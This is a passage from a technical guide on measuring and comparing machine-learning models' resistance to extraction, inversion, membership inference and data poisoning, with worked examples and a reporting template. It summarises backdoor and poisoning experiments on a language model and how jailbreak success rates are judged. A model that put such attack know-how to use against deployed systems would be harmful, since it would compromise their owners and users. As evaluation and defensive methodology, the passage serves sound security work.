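Resistance ranges from 0, when the attack did as well as any attack could, to 1, when the attacker did no better than somebody without access to the model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used the same idea for membership inference in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. A random guess about membership is right half the time, so they reported the attacker's *advantage*, which is 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). An attack with 75.67% accuracy has an advantage of 51.34%, so the model's resistance is 0.49.

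The bank's page might look like this, with invented baselines.

| Test | Result | No-attack baseline | Worst case | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 88% | 0% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Inversion | 31% | 0% | 96% | 0.68 |
| Poisoning | 94% | 2% | 100% | 0.06 |

The extraction baseline is close to zero because outsiders don't know which name goes with which face. The worst case for inversion is 96% because, in this example, the second classifier recognises only 96% of real photographs of the clients. The poisoning baseline is 2% because a clean model already classifies 2% of people wearing the sunglasses as the target client.

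The choice of baseline can greatly change how two models compare. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library with attacks for extraction, reconstruction and poisoning, among other risks, and separate measures for each. Waheed and colleagues' copies of one type of network agreed with the target on 94.8% of CelebA face photographs, while the best copy that Liu and colleagues made of the same type of network agreed on about 81%. If we subtract agreement from 1, Liu and colleagues' network looks almost four times as resistant (0.19 against 0.05). But their network chose among eight classes and was right 73.4% of the time, while Waheed and colleagues' chose between two and was right 91.4% of the time. With each target's own accuracy as the baseline, the resistances are 0.71 for Liu and colleagues' network and 0.60 for Waheed and colleagues'.

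A baseline measured on one model also can't be used to score a model with a different defence. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B, a language model they had adapted to classify short texts, and defended it with ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. The attack success rate stayed near 8% whether they poisoned 6 records or 3,367. ONION had removed the trigger from every test input, so the remaining 8% is presumably ordinary error, and the true resistance is close to 1 rather than 0.92. With a different defence and 6 poisoned records, the success rate was 1.3%. A baseline of 8% would give that model a resistance above 1.

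The worst case is harder to choose because nobody knows what the best possible attack would achieve. For example, Liu and colleagues measured 92.7% agreement for the Fashion-MNIST classifier, which gives a resistance of 0.80 if the baseline is 90.9% and the worst case is 100%. But Jagielski and colleagues' attacker peaked at 93.7% on the same dataset, even with the exact training data. With that as the worst case, the resistance falls to 0.36. The scorecard should therefore print the baseline and worst case next to the resistance, so that a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate it.

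### Two models and four ways to combine the scores

Suppose the bank is choosing between two classifiers. Model A resists extraction and inversion well but is easy to poison. Model B has mediocre resistance to all three attacks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Inversion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Poisoning | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 |
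| Mean with 60% weight on poisoning | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model A wins on the plain mean and loses on everything else.

Taking the mean treats an extra 0.1 of resistance as worth the same for every attack and at every level. This makes sense if the bank's expected loss from each attack rises in proportion to the attacker's success and a successful attack of any kind would cost it the same. If poisoning would cost three times as much as either of the others, it should get 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, which gives the last row of the table. A bank that trains once on its own data might give poisoning 5%, and model A would then score higher, by 0.82 to 0.60.

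Giving poisoning slightly more weight reverses the ranking produced by the plain mean, which weights each family at 33%. If poisoning has weight *w* and the other two families share the rest equally, model A scores 0.85 − 0.65*w*, which falls below 0.6 once *w* passes about 38%.

The minimum is suitable when an attacker can find and exploit the model's weakest defense and the attacks would do similar harm. It does not reflect improvements in the other defenses. If model B's resistance to inversion rose from 0.6 to 0.9, its score would stay at 0.6. The minimum also tends to be too low when several results are close together. If model B's three true values are all 0.6 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measurement will average about 0.56.

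The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. That product is 0.14 for model A and 0.22 for model B. It would be the probability that all three attacks fail if the attacks were independent and each score were the probability that an attack fails, but resistance to extraction isn't a probability, because a copy can partly succeed. The geometric mean is useful because it rises most when a given increase goes to the lowest score. Raising model A's poisoning score from 0.2 to 0.4 would lift its geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.66, while adding the same 0.2 to its inversion score would lift it only to 0.56. If any of the three scores is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

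"Equal weights" can also be misleading, because the team's choice of worst cases already affects how much each score counts. In the table, model A's poisoning score of 0.2 corresponds to an attack success rate of 80%, and model B's 0.6 to 40%, if the baseline is zero. Suppose the team decides that 80% is the realistic worst case, because no attack in its suite succeeded more often. Model A's poisoning score drops to 0 and model B's to 0.5. Both models now have a mean of 0.57, although the test results and the stated weights have not changed.

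### Defences that move several lines

The bank often can't improve one line without changing the others, but all four formulas treat the lines as if it could. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how defences against one risk affect others, and suggest that most of these effects come from overfitting and memorisation. They measure memorisation of each record by how much including it in the training data raises the model's chance of classifying it correctly. A model can memorise without overfitting. In a small artificial example, their model was equally accurate on training data and new data but still memorised records near the boundary between the classes.

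Their survey also shows that one design choice can improve some scores and worsen others. A larger model tends to be easier to backdoor and more vulnerable to membership inference, but harder to copy. If the bank switched to a bigger network, its extraction score might improve while its poisoning score got worse. The evidence on backdoors is indirect, because it comes from research on watermarks, which owners plant in their own models. Duddu and colleagues also mark many combinations of defence and risk as unexplored.

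Liu and colleagues measured one such relationship. Across their target models, the success of membership inference and the success of extraction had a correlation of −0.821, so models that leaked membership more tended to be harder to copy. However, the models were trained on four datasets of differing difficulty, and all had reached 100% accuracy on their training data. As with the finding on overfitting, low accuracy on new pictures could explain the poor copies, and it also makes members of the training set easier to spot. A strong correlation across datasets could therefore appear even if the two risks were unrelated among models trained on the same data.

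Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem. They measured the attacks at different points in training on two face datasets. Between 10 and 100 passes through the data, membership inference became more successful and extraction became less successful. This is better evidence of a trade-off because the dataset stayed the same within each comparison, but the bank still can't skip one test and estimate its result from the other.

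Liu and colleagues found that training with differential privacy (DP-SGD) reduced membership inference to roughly chance in most tests but did not reliably stop the other attacks, and on CelebA it made the model easier to copy. The table uses their results for a small network attacked with black-box access and shadow data.

| | No defence | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | 70.6% | 65.4% |
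| Membership inference accuracy | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| Copy's agreement with the target | 80.3% | 90.3% |
| Resistance to membership inference | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Resistance to extraction | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The mean of the two resistances falls only from 0.69 to 0.64, even though one reaches a perfect score and the other collapses. The extraction figures are rough because they use the target's accuracy as the baseline. Extraction resistance may fall because noisy training produces a simpler model, which is easier to imitate. But the effect doesn't hold everywhere. Agreement barely changed on Fashion-MNIST with shadow data, and it fell on the other two datasets.

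DP-SGD can also protect against poisoning, though it wasn't designed to. Waheed and colleagues tested it on their Llama classifier, trained on 67,349 records. These are the attack success rates, in per cent. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

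Measured against zero, the model's resistance at ε = 1 is 0.98, 0.50 or 0.01, depending on the dose. Testing only one dose could therefore suggest that DP-SGD nearly eliminates the backdoor or that it has almost no effect. Waheed and colleagues explain that DP-SGD suppresses a few poisoned records as outliers, but thousands of similar records pull the model in the same direction and together overwhelm the limit on each record's influence. The formal guarantee can't explain the good result at 67 records, because even at ε = 1 its limit is far too loose for that many. That protection was observed in experiments with one attack, and a stronger attack might get past it.

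A defence against evasion can lower a model's privacy scores. *Adversarial training* shows the model altered images during training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Song and colleagues found that this makes membership inference easier, because the model's predictions become steady when its training images are altered but much less so when new images are. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way was right on 96% of altered training images and 47% of altered test images. Membership inference was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 75.7% against this one, so resistance fell from 0.85 to 0.49. Across all their tests, the attacker's advantage rose by a factor of up to 4.5.

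The tester may miss this loss of privacy without a membership inference attack that suits the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the usual attack's accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.3%. When Song and colleagues altered each image before querying the model, accuracy reached 64.5%.

Adversarial training may also make a model easier to copy. In Waheed and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, copies of the target with the most adversarial training agreed with it on about 87% of images, even though the target was right only about 62% of the time. Agreement was roughly 8 percentage points lower for a target with less adversarial training. The researchers caution that the effect might disappear with stronger defences and newer networks.

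Attackers can also combine families of attack. *Truth Serum* (2022) tests whether poisoning the training data can make a model leak more, using membership inference, attribute inference and the extraction of text from language models. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning did increase leakage. None of the formulas above can capture such an attack, because each line describes an attacker who uses only one type of attack. The bank has already trained poisoned classifiers for the poisoning test, so to check for this it only needs to run the membership test on them. The result should have its own line, with the clean controls as the comparison.

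For the same reason, the bank should rerun the whole suite after adding any defence, including the lines that the defence isn't supposed to affect.

### FRAME's risk score

A different approach is to score the risk from each attack and leave the model's overall robustness alone. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a largely automatic way to do this. The owner of a system picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, how well it is protected and how much each kind of harm would matter. FRAME then gives every attack on a fixed list a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

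risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

This version applies when there is only one way to carry out the attack. If the attacker could work either digitally or physically, for example with a doctored image file or printed spectacle frames, FRAME multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood for each route, then combines the two as 1 − (1 − *L*₁)(1 − *L*₂).

The impact formula appears to contain a mistake. Each possible harm has a severity *s* from 0 to 1, and the paper prints

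impact = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

According to the accompanying text, impact increases with the number of harms and their severity, but in the printed formula it decreases. For an attack that has a likelihood of 0.6 and causes one harm, the formula gives a risk of 0.6 out of 10 if the severity is 0.9, and 5.4 if the severity is only 0.1. Subtracting the whole product from 1 would reverse these two results and match the text. The published results suggest that the software does something like this. In the paper's main example, a system that ranks product reviews, the owners worried most about manipulated rankings, and the attacks that manipulate rankings had the highest scores. Any tool built from the paper would still need the corrected formula.

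To score feasibility, FRAME multiplies the answers about what the attacker can do, takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. If the bank made every attack ten times less feasible, the most feasible one would still get 1. The scores can therefore help the bank rank the threats to one system, but they can't show that one system is safer than another, or that this year's system is safer than last year's. The questionnaire also leaves out the number of queries an attack needs, which the experts who reviewed FRAME suggested adding.

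The success rates come from published papers. Shapira and colleagues searched prominent journals and conferences for work published since 2010, and used ChatGPT-4o to extract a record of each attack, including the type of model and how often the attack worked. When no record exactly matches the system, FRAME averages the results of less similar attacks and gives closer matches more weight. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

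The dataset may have too few records of extraction and inversion attacks. Attacks on integrity, mostly evasion and poisoning, make up over 80% of it, and attacks on availability another 4%. That leaves less than 16% for all privacy attacks, where Shapira and colleagues put extraction and the reconstruction of training data. More than half of the publications concern computer vision, so the owner of a language model would have even fewer close matches. Published success rates also tend to come from favourable conditions, as the re-tests of poisoning attacks showed. FRAME's estimate would stay the same even if the bank's own inversion test recovered no faces. The bank could fix this by replacing the published rates with its own results wherever it has them.

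Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a defence, using adversarial training as the example. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against adversarially trained models, so an attack with a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% after the defence drops to 1.8. But the old score already includes a success rate. If that rate was 50%, replacing it with 30% would give 3.6, twice the published method's result. Under the published method, the score would fall from 6.0 to 3.0 even if the defence had no effect and the attack succeeded half the time both before and after.

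In the product review example, this update cut the scores of the two evasion attacks from 5.98 and 5.59 to 1.80 and 1.68. It left the privacy scores unchanged because adversarial training doesn't defend against privacy attacks. Song and colleagues' results suggest that at least the membership score should have gone up.

The evidence that FRAME works is favourable but fairly weak. Shapira and colleagues applied it to six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. The people who worked on the systems agreed with its rankings, and three experts, answering as a group, rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. However, the experts had already seen FRAME's scores, which may have influenced their ratings. Asking them to rank the threats before seeing its output would have been a better test.

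### Whether to publish one number

A single figure is useful because a manager given three lines will probably combine them anyway, using weights that nobody has written down. A published formula at least lets colleagues see the weights and dispute them. A single number is also convenient for tracking one model over time. If the bank retrains its classifier every month and scores it with the same suite, formula and reference points, the security team can treat a sudden drop as a reason to check the individual lines.

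The objections are more serious when people outside the bank see the score. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as a system's ability to protect its integrity, availability and confidentiality from attack. A bank can't freely trade one of these for another. The classifier's excellent resistance to poisoning doesn't help a client whose face has leaked, and no choice of weights makes preventing leaks and resisting poisoning equivalent for everyone who reads the score.

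Suppliers can also raise a published mean by improving only the resistance that is easiest to improve. Suppose model B's supplier hides the output probabilities, and its resistance to extraction rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Its mean rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and it overtakes model A without becoming any harder to poison or invert. There is nothing wrong with hiding the probabilities, but it doesn't help a buyer who mainly fears poisoning.

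Leaving out a test can be an even easier way to raise the score. The bank's three resistances have a mean of 0.29, but if the security team had never run the poisoning test, the mean of the other two would be 0.40. The scorecard should therefore show a combined score only when every attack family in the specification has a result. Otherwise, it should print "not scored" and name the missing test.

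Accuracy should be reported beside the combined score but not included in it. Readers need it to judge whether the model is useful, since a classifier that gives every photograph the same name reveals almost nothing about its clients and would score very well on inversion. Including accuracy in the score can also hide weaker robustness. In the formula used by Talluri's toolkit, which gives accuracy a weight of 40%, 10 extra percentage points of accuracy cancel out a 10-point rise in the average attack success rate.

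The bank should publish the separate scores and put any combined figure underneath them. The minimum is better than the mean for that figure, because a high score can't offset a low one and the reader can see which test produced it. Its main weakness is that it doesn't reflect improvements in the other scores, but this matters less when those scores are on the same page. The bank's summary could then read "Lowest resistance: 0.06, poisoning by a labelling contractor with 2,000 photographs. Mean of three families, equally weighted: 0.29."

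## Comparing scores between models

Suppose a supplier offers the bank a classifier whose lowest resistance is 0.20, while the lowest for the bank's own classifier is 0.06. The supplier's classifier may still be no harder to attack, because the supplier may have allowed fewer queries, used a stricter definition of a successful attack or tested only a few clients.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. It distinguishes an *estimate*, the number a test produces, from an *estimand*, the unknown quantity the estimate is meant to approximate. The first condition, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however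 many patients took part. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each estimate accurately measures its estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues developed their argument in the context of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a language model gives an answer it should refuse. They exclude attacks that require a model's parameters or access to its fine-tuning, because those need a different formal setup. So their definitions don't directly cover white-box inversion or poisoning, but the two conditions still apply once the tester defines the estimand.

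For inversion, the quantity to estimate can be the share of clients whose faces a given attacker would recover. For extraction, which has no separate successes to count, it can be the average agreement between the original model and the copies that an attacker with a given budget would train. For poisoning, it can be the attack's average success rate over all the models that the training procedure might produce from the poisoned data.

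Two membership tests can also measure different quantities. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes several versions of the test. If the tester retrains the model with the same record and the same remaining data, changing only the random seed, the result measures the risk to that record in that dataset. If the tester also draws new training data each time, the result is an average over many possible datasets.

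Two models' scores are comparable if they measure the same thing, even if the test procedures differ. For example, a tester may need a different inversion attack for each defence, but the results are comparable if both estimate what an attacker with the same access and budget could achieve. Using the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one supplier may have trained its model on the test data.

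### Counting attempts

If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*K*

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. One supplier could therefore report 5% and another 64% for equally vulnerable models. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this problem. One attack method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the original researchers had generated 392 answers per request for the first and one for the second.

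A tester can't always convert between one-attempt and many-attempt results, because some clients may be easier to recover than others. Suppose an attack on classifier X has a 5% chance of recovering each of 100 clients on every attempt. Against classifier Y, it always recovers the same 10 clients and never the other 90. With one attempt per client, the attack recovers about 5 clients from X and 10 from Y, so X looks safer. With 20 attempts per client, it recovers about 64 from X and still only 10 from Y. The bank should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, and ideally report results for both one attempt and many.

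Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, apply the same arithmetic to memorised text. If a model has a probability *q* of producing a passage on one attempt, the number of attempts needed to extract it with probability *p* is at least

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

In one published example, a model had a 16.2% chance of completing a passage correctly on each attempt, so 14 attempts would give at least a 90% chance of success. The usual test, which always takes the most likely next token, missed the passage because the right token ranked second at one point. The gap between the usual test and one that allows repeated attempts was wider for larger models. Comparing a small model with a large one on a single attempt could therefore understate how much more the large one leaks.

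Counting any success in 20 attempts makes sense if the attacker can recognise a success. A thief who extracts possible credit card numbers, for example, can check them elsewhere. But an attacker with 20 portraits of a stranger may not know which is the good likeness. In that case, the tester should choose one portrait by a rule the attacker could use, before the judge sees any. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed portraits and its errors are independent, 20 attempts would produce an apparent success for about 64% of clients even if the attack never worked.

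The same problem arises when a tester combines runs. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) defines an attack's *coverage* as the members it correctly identifies in at least one of several runs with different seeds. If two runs each identify 100 members and have 60 in common, the average is 100 but the coverage is 140. In a backdoor test with five pairs of sunglasses, the tester could report the success rate of the best pair, or count a photograph as a success if any of the five pairs works on it, which gives an equal or higher rate.

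### Judges that favour one model

A judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different if it makes different mistakes on each one's outputs.

Measured attack success rates can differ between two systems even when the true rates are the same and the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge labels 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes for one system, and 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the other.

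Ho and colleagues found a real case in their inversion tests. For the network described earlier, a ResNet18, the usual evaluation classifier accepted 91.39% of PPA's reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.37%. For MaxViT, a different type of network trained on the same faces, the figures were 79.48% and 30.19%. The classifier therefore made MaxViT look about 12 points safer, partly because it wrongly accepted fewer of MaxViT's failed reconstructions (77%, against 90% for the ResNet18, by Gemini's labels). MaxViT does slightly worse by Gemini's labels, but the 1.8-point gap is smaller than the variation from rewording Gemini's question, so the evidence supports a tie better than a reversal.

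Commercial scores can have the same weakness. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes a score from 0 to 1 for how well a generative AI application resists jailbreaks and similar attacks. The software looks for phrases that indicate a refusal, and IBM warns that different models may use different phrases. A model that answers an attack with a clarifying question gets no credit, even if it reveals nothing. IBM also says scores vary slightly between runs. The attacks need periodic updates, according to IBM, so two scores a year apart may come from different tests.

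Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model. The bank could have people label a random sample of reconstructions from each classifier and use the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates for that classifier. It could then correct both results, as in the inversion test, before comparing them.

### Sampling error

An attack that fails on all 100 clients, as in the earlier inversion example, could still have a true success rate of about 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. This upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 1%, the bank would need to test about 300 clients with no successes.

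The usual formula for the standard error gives zero here, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 successes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. Its upper end is above 3% partly because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.

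Sampling error can also make a published ranking unreliable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original test conditions, three poisoning attacks succeeded 92%, 88% and 86% of the time, with standard errors of about 3 percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 15 points, so these trials don't show which attack was best. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 100 trials for each attack used only ten trained networks.

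Results from the same network, client or document tend to be similar, so counting each as an independent trial exaggerates the precision. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Suppose the bank trains ten poisoned classifiers, tries the sunglasses on 1,000 photographs with each, and gets an average success rate of 50%. Treating these as 10,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 0.5 points. If the success rate varies between classifiers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct standard error is about 6 points.

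Repeating the attack on the same clients has limited value for a similar reason, and the bank would often learn more by testing more clients. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Even unlimited repetition cuts it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

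When two models have the same clients, the tester can compare them more precisely client by client. Suppose an attack recovers 31 of 100 clients from the bank's current classifier and 20 of the same 100 from a proposed replacement. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 11 points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 23. If the attack recovered 18 clients from both classifiers, 13 only from the current one and 2 only from the replacement, then the difference depends only on the 15 clients with different results, and the interval narrows to about 3 to 18 points.

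That narrower interval uses the Bonett–Price method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for paired yes-or-no results from a single run. The method adds one to each of the two unequal counts, making them 14 and 3, and adds two to the number of clients. This prevents the interval from shrinking to zero width when the counts are small.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. Miller's paper says in one example that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference by a third, but its formula gives a half.

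More comparisons produce more false differences. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a test of general knowledge. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To compare two classifiers on three lines, the bank would use 98.3% intervals instead of 95%.

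### What has to match

Before ranking two scores, the bank should check the following.

| Item | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Task and number of classes | Unrelated models agree more often when they choose between 2 classes than among 4,000 |
| Training data | Some datasets are easier to copy or memorise, and 1% poison means a different number of records in each |
| Clean accuracy | A poorly trained model can look hard to attack |
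| Access | One attacker sees probabilities and the other sees only names |
| Auxiliary data | The attacker's photographs resemble one model's training data more closely |
| Budget | One attacker has more queries, computing time or poisoned records |
| Success criterion | The judges, thresholds or counting rules differ |
| Suite version | An update adds a stronger attack or repairs a faulty one |
| Seeds | One tester reports the average of ten runs and the other reports the best |

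Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SecurityNet*, show how much the attacker's images and choice of network can affect a copied model's accuracy. They collected 910 public image classifiers and tried to copy 389 that developers had trained for high accuracy. By default, their attacker had half of the target's training images. Replacing these with images from ImageNet lowered the copies' accuracy by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10 models and 41.7% for models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Using a larger network for the copy lowered its accuracy by 29.0% on CIFAR-10.

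The effect of clean accuracy depended on how well the models were trained. Among the well-trained models, those with higher accuracy were harder to copy, with a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-10. But among a group of poorly trained models from security research, the copy's accuracy rose almost exactly in line with the target's. Many of those copies agreed closely with their targets, including on the mistakes, so a tester who reported only the copy's accuracy would have mistaken a bad classifier for a robust one. Some of the poorly trained models also seemed less vulnerable to membership inference than better models with a similar gap between training and test accuracy.

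The study is better evidence that the settings matter than that modern models are hard to copy. The researchers trained each substitute for only 30 passes with one set of training settings, so the larger substitutes may have needed more training. They also found that one membership attack did better on ImageNet models when it used the three highest probabilities instead of all 1,000. Running the same attack on a ten-class model and a 1,000-class model could therefore put the attacker at a disadvantage against the 1,000-class model.

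The bank doesn't have to remove every difference. If one supplier's API returns only names, that restriction is part of the product, and the bank should test it as sold. A second test with the same access to both models would show whether any advantage comes from the model or the API. Clean accuracy will rarely match, so the bank should report it for both models and measure a separate no-attack baseline for each. If the bank can neither match a test condition nor adjust for it, it should report both results without ranking them.

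### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest comparison is of one model before and after a change. The task, the clients and the training data stay the same, so the bank can compare results client by client. If it only changes what the API returns, it doesn't have to train a new model. If it adds a defence during training, however, some of the difference in scores may come from the randomness of training.

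Suppose the number of recovered clients varies with a standard deviation of 4 when the classifier is retrained without any defence. The difference between two training runs then has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so a fall from 31 clients to 24 is weak evidence that the defence works. To test the defence, the bank should train several classifiers with it and several without. To choose between two finished classifiers, it only has to test those two, because it will deploy one of them.

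Comparing two models takes more care when they were trained on the same data but have different architectures. The clients still match across the two models, and a poisoning contractor can mislabel the same photographs for both. But an extraction attacker may have an advantage against the target whose architecture matches the substitute's. The tester should try substitutes of both architectures against each target and report the best result within the same total budget. The judge's errors may also differ between the models, as they did for ResNet18 and MaxViT.

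Comparing two suppliers' models is hardest when neither supplier discloses its training data. Suppose both offer a bank a finished classifier that detects forged identity documents. The bank can compare them on extraction by sending the same documents to both, training a copy of each classifier on its answers, and measuring how often each copy agrees with its original on another common set. It should use its own unpublished documents, because one supplier may have trained on a public collection. It can estimate the baseline agreement by training models on its documents with true labels instead of the classifiers' answers.

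The bank can't run a proper membership test without a list of training records, and it can't run a poisoning test on a finished model. It could ask both suppliers to run their training procedures on a dataset it provides, with the same number of poisoned documents hidden in each copy. This would compare the procedures but not the products on sale, which were trained on other data. If either supplier refuses, the scorecard should mark poisoning as "not compared".

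### A reporting template and a rule for ties

Miller suggests reporting the difference between two models with its own interval, because readers can't work out a paired interval from two separate scores. The bank's comparison might look like the table below, which again uses invented numbers. Above the table, the bank states that both classifiers have the same 4,000 classes and 200,000 training photographs, gives their accuracies as 94.1% and 93.5%, and names the version of the attack suite.

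| | Extraction | Inversion with the parameters | Poisoning by a labelling contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | 100,000 photographs of strangers | The same 100,000 photographs | The photographs the contractor handles |
| Budget | 100,000 queries | 3,000 steps, one attempt per client | 2,000 poisoned photographs |
| Success criterion | Copy gives the same name as the target | Three of five people recognise the client | Classifier gives the attacker's chosen name |
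| No-attack baseline, both classifiers | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Current classifier | 88% | 31% | 94% |
| Replacement | 86% | 20% | 81% |
| Difference, with 98.3% interval | 2 points (0.2 to 3.8) | 11 points (1 to 20) | 13 points (−1 to 27) |
| Independent trials | 10 copies of each | 100 clients, paired | 10 trained models of each |
| Verdict | Tie | Replacement is more resistant | Unresolved |

Before testing, the bank chooses the smallest difference in scores that would matter to it, here 5 percentage points. It declares a tie if the whole interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. If the interval extends beyond those limits but excludes zero, the bank ranks the two models. In all other cases, the comparison is unresolved and needs more trials.

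The two classifiers tie on extraction because the difference between their scores is too small to matter, even though its interval excludes zero. The poisoning gap is larger than the inversion gap, but it is unresolved because the attack's success rate varied so much between the trained models. If the bank later adds a third classifier, it should compare every pair, because two classifiers that each tie with the third may not tie with each other.

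Declaring a tie can take more data than finding a large difference. If 15% of clients have different results on the two classifiers, with half favoring each classifier, the bank would need about 350 clients for the interval to fit between −5 and 5. With the 100 clients in its specification, the bank couldn't declare a tie on inversion even if the attack succeeded on the same number of clients for both classifiers.

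## Using the scorecard in a deployment decision

A comparison can show that one model is more resistant than another, but not whether either is good enough to deploy. That depends on who can reach the model, where its training data came from and how much harm a successful attack would do.

### One scorecard, two decisions

Suppose a hospital and a manufacturer each fine-tune the same open language model on 20,000 documents. The hospital uses letters to its patients, and anyone will be able to query its model through a public API. The manufacturer uses posts scraped from repair forums, and only its 80 engineers will have access. The two models get identical scorecard results, which are invented for this example.

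| Test | Budget | Result | No-attack baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 50,000 queries | The copy closes 40% of the gap between the open model and the target | 0% |
| Memorised text | 1,000 attempts per record | The tester recovers 6 of 300 planted records | 0 |
| Poisoning | 250 poisoned documents | The trigger works 90% of the time | 1% |

The hospital shouldn't deploy its model. If real letters leak as often as the planted ones, outsiders could recover about 400 of them, each describing a patient's illness. The poisoning result is less urgent because an outsider would first have to get 250 letters into the hospital's records. The poisoning result would matter more if the hospital also trained on messages that patients send in.

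The leak is a minor problem for the manufacturer because most of the posts are still on the forums, although some may contain personal details that their authors have since deleted. But anyone can write on a forum, so planting 250 posts might take one person a few weeks. The attacker would also need to get the trigger into a question, perhaps by hiding it in a supplier's email that an engineer pastes into the model.

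The manufacturer could still start using its model for low-stakes work. The poisoning result shows what would happen if someone had planted the posts, and perhaps nobody has, whereas the hospital's letters are certainly in its model's training data. The manufacturer could require engineers to check every pressure or voltage the model gives against the official manual, and could fix its data collection before the next training run.

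### Setting pass marks

Both organisations would get the same combined score, but separate pass marks for each attack family can explain why they should decide differently. They might set the following marks before the tests.

| Family | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | None; report the result | None; report the result |
| Memorised text | Fewer than 0.1% of planted records | None for public posts |
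| Poisoning | Trigger works at most 5% of the time with 20 poisoned letters | Trigger works at most 5% of the time when an attacker writes 1,000 posts |

Both organisations allow the same success rate for poisoning attacks, but at very different doses, because a forum accepts posts from strangers and the hospital's records system doesn't. Neither organisation sets a mark for extraction. The manufacturer's engineers have little reason to copy a model trained on public posts, and the hospital has decided that it wouldn't mind if a rival copied its model's ability to explain illnesses. A company that sells access to its model would need a strict mark for extraction.

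A model should pass only if the upper end of the interval for its result is below the pass mark. Otherwise, a smaller test would make passing easier. If the tester recovers none of 300 planted records, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 200 of the hospital's letters. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need to plant about 3,000 records, which it could spread over ten training runs, and the tester would have to recover none of them.

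Even 0.1% is 20 letters. If the hospital finds that unacceptable, removing names and other identifying details from the letters before training would be better than continuing to enlarge the test.

### How FRAME's rankings compared with experts' judgement

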